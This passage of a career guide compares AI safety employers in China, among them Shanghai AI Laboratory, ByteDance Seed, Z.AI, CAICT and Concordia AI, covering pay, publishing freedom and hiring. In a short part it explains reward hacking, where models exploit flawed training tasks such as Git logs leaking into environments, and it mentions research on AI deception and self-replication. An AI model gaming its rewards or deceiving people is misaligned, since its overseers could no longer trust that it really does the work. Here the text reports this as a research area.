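Zhou's best example is a doctoral student whose idea the laboratory adopted. The student became a "trainee researcher" (见习研究员) and led a larger team than senior researchers did. Zhou concluded that the authority to lead a team need not depend on rank. But this is one success story, chosen by management, and the student's name and field are not public.

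The careers of safety staff fit Zhou's account fairly well. Wang joined in October 2022, after a doctorate on graph learning, and worked on safety evaluation systems and simulations. After two years of "excellent" ratings, Wang moved to the safety center in October 2024, and by July 2025 was a core lead for the parts of SafeWork-R1 that handle outside knowledge and search. Despite taking on responsibility quickly, Wang was still an assistant researcher in late 2025. Wang's path suggests that someone already at the laboratory can transfer into safety from another field.

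Liu rose faster. After finishing a doctorate in March 2024, Liu joined the lab in April and co-led version 1.5 of the risk report less than two years later.

These people all stayed and did well, and they wrote their own web pages. No former member of the safety staff is known to have published an account, and the promotion criteria, contract lengths and turnover rate are also unknown. Current interns are probably the best people to ask, and it would be useful to ask them how many of last year's interns wanted a joint PhD place and how many got one.

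### Pay, destinations and foreign applicants

The laboratory's pay is unknown at every level. In its 2021 notice, the laboratory promised "competitive" pay and help with housing, medical care and schooling, but gave no figures. The headline of the 网易 repost gives a maximum postdoc salary of 700,000 yuan a year, but that was the highest offer among 123 employers across the city in 2022.

The nearest comparison for intern pay is a smaller institute in Shanghai's Qingpu district that Fudan University helps to run. In August 2026 the institute, 上海市青浦复旦未来技术研究院 (2026), advertised 300 to 450 yuan a day for master's students and 350 to 500 for doctoral students, plus a room or 2,000 yuan a month toward rent. A master's student working 22 days a month would earn about 6,600 to 9,900 yuan. Shanghai AI Laboratory may pay more or less, so interns moving to the city for six months may want to agree on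 pay and housing before accepting.

Former interns seem to have good options. Liu's notice lists ByteDance, Tencent and the laboratory itself as destinations, along with further study at Peking University and at universities in Singapore, Canada and the United States. OpenDataLab says former members of the data team have gone to places including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and the National University of Singapore. Neither list includes numbers or shows how many former interns still work on safety, and recruitment pages naturally mention the best outcomes.

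The laboratory looks for people abroad. Its summer 2025 round was open to candidates worldwide, and it recruited in Sweden in 2026. It also helped organize a computer science summer school in Shanghai on July 12–25, 2026, for students at universities outside mainland China. Zhiyuan College (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University hosted the school. If the school runs again, a foreign student could use it to meet people from the laboratory before committing to half a year there.

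It is unclear how much Chinese a foreigner needs. The safety papers are in English, but Liu's notice and the campus notice for 2026 graduates are in Chinese, and a researcher who can't read Chinese would struggle with standards work. It is also unknown whether the laboratory sponsors visas for interns, restricts foreigners' access to some projects or computing clusters, or requires approval before staff publish sensitive results. A foreign applicant would benefit from getting written answers to these questions before giving up another offer.

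## How the job compares with other safety work in China

Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of the better places in China to publish frontier safety research, but probably not the best place to change a model that millions of people use. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, now looks better for that, at least on paper. Universities have most of the research groups, state institutes have a direct route into official testing, and independent work is hard to fund.

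| Employer | Models and computing power | Freedom to publish | Influence on models people use | Influence on policy | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Trains its own models; safety team's share of computing power unknown | Strong record; approval rules unknown | No known case of safety work delaying a release | High, especially on standards | Recruits often; number of safety posts unknown |
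| Companies | Probably the best, if ByteDance keeps its promises | Uncertain | Highest | Mostly indirect | Ten researchers at ByteDance (October 2026) |
| State institutes | CAICT tests companies' models; computing power unknown | Reports and test results | Indirect, through certificates | High | Unknown |
| Universities | Downloadable models; probably less computing power | Probably the greatest | Low | Varies by professor | Most key groups; number of places unknown |
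| Independent groups | Mostly models that others have released | Concordia AI publishes a lot | Indirect, through shared frameworks | Concordia AI has good access | Few |

### Is the laboratory a main employer?

No known headcount compares Chinese institutions, so the best evidence is a count of papers. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, released on July 14, counted 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. The field was much smaller two years earlier, when *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month and listed 11 key groups.

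One paper in ten is a lot for a single institution, but it is a poor measure of jobs. A joint PhD student's paper can count for both the laboratory and a university, and an intern can publish a paper without getting a permanent post.

One rough estimate, from CMLKevin and Sun (2026) in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, is that each of the main Chinese AI companies has 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. If nine large companies each had a team that size, they would employ 45 to 90 people in total. The laboratory credited 21 people on version 1.5 of its risk report, more than twice the highest estimate for a single company, but some of them came from other departments and some may have been interns.

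Although these figures are not conclusive, the laboratory may well be the largest single employer of frontier safety researchers in China. It probably doesn't employ most of them.

### Companies

ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, created a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department in October 2026 and began looking for ten researchers worldwide. The posts are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, so someone who can't move to China could still apply. Seed promised the team computing power comparable to that of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory is not known to have promised its safety staff anything similar.

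The research plan includes safety training at each stage of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, and tools to monitor and explain what a model does. The department will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Yan Lin leads the department and reports directly to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. This should help when a test result is inconvenient, although Wu is also responsible for making Seed's models more capable. Members of ByteDance's Responsible AI team and some of its Chat team are transferring in, so new hires will have colleagues who already know the company's models.

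*ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that The Paper called ByteDance's new department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. That is true only if Shanghai AI Laboratory doesn't count as a frontier lab, since its safety center is at least two years old. The public details about ByteDance's department come from an internal email and a recruitment post, which both describe plans. The department has no track record yet, and it may already have filled some of the ten positions.

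Other companies seem less willing to assign staff to safety work. CMLKevin and Sun heard from employees that project leads want their senior researchers working on capabilities, and that companies see any slowdown in development as too costly. The two are seeking money and partners to place their own staff inside these companies, so they have a reason to stress the shortage of safety staff. But employees of AI companies often take their safety courses, so the two are better placed than most outsiders to know.

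Their proposal is a good example of safety work that directly changes a model. Companies train models on practice tasks, often bought from outside vendors, and reward them for success. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. CMLKevin and Sun report that two-thirds of the training environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to code. Fixing such flaws before training changes what the model learns.

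Public evidence of safety testing is also limited. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, and just nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. The companies may have run private tests. The count also goes back to 2021, when publishing such results was less common everywhere, so it understates current practice if the companies have improved. Still, a researcher joining one of them should ask to see what its safety staff have been allowed to publish.

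Z.AI, a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University, is the other company worth a close look. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) describes a "billion-dollar interpretability bet" by Z.AI and a staged release of its GLM-5.3 model. The newsletter ranks these among the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer. The number of safety openings at Z.AI is unknown.

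In November 2026 Z.AI and Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which covers models whose parameters anyone can download. It adapts the red and yellow lines from Framework 2.0, the newer version of the laboratory's Framework. Developers can't recall open-weight models or watch how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards with further training.

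Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from it. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of skill than one that stays on the developer's servers. They also add "societal resilience" to the Framework's three questions about environment, threat source and capability. A model might be acceptable in a society with strong cyber defenses and DNA-synthesis checks, but too dangerous in one without them.

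A developer can release the weights of a green-zone model in full. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, for example to vetted researchers, and a developer must suspend or postpone the release of a red-zone model. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

This is more concrete than a general promise to be careful, but the thresholds depend on the developer's "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions, and Tse and colleagues accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Someone who works mainly on that risk will find more to do under the laboratory's own Framework.

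The Z.AI document also shows that the laboratory's research can reach products it doesn't own, because its staff helped write the thresholds that Z.AI has now adapted. It is much less clear whether they influenced GLM-5.3, because the staged release came before the open-weight framework.

Other employers may have relevant jobs under different titles. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking in agents and limits on the cyberattack skills of Moonshot's Kimi model. Foreign customers could create more such work if they start asking for evidence of safety, because companies will need people to produce it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that a growing share of Chinese AI labs' revenue comes from abroad. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is considering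 disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models.

### State institutes and universities

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank, supplies a vice-chair of WG9, the national AI safety standards group, and also tests models. Companies registered their models for its June and July 2026 evaluations, and CAICT planned to publish the results and issue certificates, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Staff can see how models from several companies perform, but the companies volunteer for the tests, and a tester who finds a problem can't retrain the model.

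CAICT also organized voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. CnAISDA repeated and slightly expanded them in 2025, but DeepSeek was absent from that second round. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A policy job can therefore involve a lot of work on commitments that companies don't fulfill.

The research topics may also differ from the laboratory's. Issue 24 of the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, ranks loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers this unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. An applicant interested in cyber misuse would fit in well there, while someone who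 wants to study deception or loss of control would probably find more colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Beijing has two more specialized employers, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. Their current openings, staff numbers and computing power are unknown, so it is hard to rank them against the laboratory. A candidate who wants to live in Beijing could ask both the same questions about computing power and permission to publish.

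Universities are the obvious option for researchers who want to choose their own topics, though the supervisor matters more than the institution. Universities probably have less computing power than the laboratory or a large company, but this matters less in China than in the United States because Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models. Tse and colleagues point out that some interpretability and alignment research needs direct access to a model's parameters, which an online service doesn't give. A doctoral student can do that work on a downloaded model without joining the company that made it. Downloaded weights don't reveal the training data or how a behavior developed during training, so researchers studying those questions are still better off at an employer that trains models.

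The joint PhD also means that a student doesn't have to choose between a university and the laboratory.

### Independent work

Concordia AI is the clearest example of an independent career in this field. The Beijing organization tests models and writes frameworks for developers. Maxwell reports that a delegation visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 to brief technical staff and other employees. Few jobs offer as much contact with both Chinese developers and foreign labs. The work suits people who prefer evaluation and policy to training models. The number of openings is unknown, but only five of its people are listed as contributors to the open-weight framework, so an applicant can't count on a place.

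Working independently is harder. Nick Corvino argued in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time roles to move into. EconoTimes checked this against national figures for charitable giving, which show 14.6 billion yuan in donations to scientific research in 2023. The figures don't show how much went to AI safety, so they neither support nor refute his claim.

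Foreign grants are not an easy substitute. An overseas nonprofit has to register an office in China or file its activities through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must go through that partner's bank account. ICNL, which tracks laws on nonprofits, says Chinese social organizations must also report international contacts and seek approval for foreign donations. A researcher offered foreign funding should get legal advice before accepting it.

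AI safety work elsewhere in China shows some signs of growth. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Nathan Goes to China* attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026, and CMLKevin and Sun run a large safety community. The hub and the community could help researchers meet collaborators, but neither is known to offer salaries to independent researchers.

### Objections to working at the laboratory

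One worry is that good safety staff make the laboratory's capability work look more responsible than it is. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that supporting China's AI industry is one of the laboratory's main purposes, and it would keep training models whether or not any particular safety researcher worked there. A defender could reply that the safety department's papers help everyone, including developers elsewhere who can use its tests or learn from its results on misevolution. That is a good reason to publish there, but weaker evidence that the laboratory's own models are safer. The same worry applies at least as strongly to ByteDance.

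Another concern is that state direction could lead a safety researcher who does standards work to help with censorship. *Anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also covers political content, and Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China has increasingly built political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI.

Moving to another Chinese employer may not solve the problem. Companies that offer chatbots to the public have to follow the content rules, and CAICT works for the government. State backing hasn't kept the laboratory from publishing on deception, self-replication and bioweapons. Official interest in these subjects may be growing. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. An applicant could ask which standards projects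 the team works on and whether staff can decline them.

A job at the laboratory could also make later work abroad harder, because a foreign employer could easily confuse the laboratory with the similarly named Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate. Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) links that institute and Zhejiang Lab to state surveillance, and criticizes Western universities, including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, for working with them. Using the laboratory's full English name on a CV could help prevent the confusion.

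The laboratory's status under US restrictions is unconfirmed. Applicants who may want to work with Americans can search the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits exports of American technology to the organizations on it. A thorough search would include all the laboratory's names, such as Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center. A listing would not in itself stop a former employee from taking a job abroad, but it could complicate joint projects and make some universities more cautious.

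Some people connected with the laboratory have international careers, such as Jing Shao in Singapore and some of Dongrui Liu's former interns in North America. These cases show that a move is possible, but not how often people try and fail. Someone who expects to apply for sensitive security work in the United States should probably choose a different employer.

### Two choices

For a second-year doctoral student at Fudan who studies deception in AI agents and wants to publish, the best option is probably to stay enrolled and spend at least six months at the laboratory as an intern. The student can run experiments on open-weight models, and many of Liu's interns write conference papers. Before starting, the student should agree on the topic, authorship and computing power with both supervisors.

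If the home supervisor refuses, the student loses little by staying at Fudan and working with the laboratory informally. ByteDance would be the better choice if the research needed access to a large model during training, but only with written permission to publish. CAICT is a poor fit for this student because it seems to have other priorities. Independent work is also a poor fit because a doctorate already provides the stable position that independent researchers lack.

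ByteDance is the best first choice for a software engineer with five years' experience who wants to change a deployed model and doesn't mind if nobody outside the company reads the results. The department plans to work on training as well as testing, and Seed has promised it substantial computing power. Z.AI comes second because it has already changed how it released a model. The laboratory comes third because, although the engineer could build excellent tests there, its safety staff are not known to have changed a release of Intern.

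Because ByteDance has only ten posts, the engineer should apply to all three. In each interview, it would be worth asking for one example of a safety result that changed a model or delayed its release, and asking who made the decision. If ByteDance can't give an example and the laboratory can, the engineer should take the laboratory's offer.
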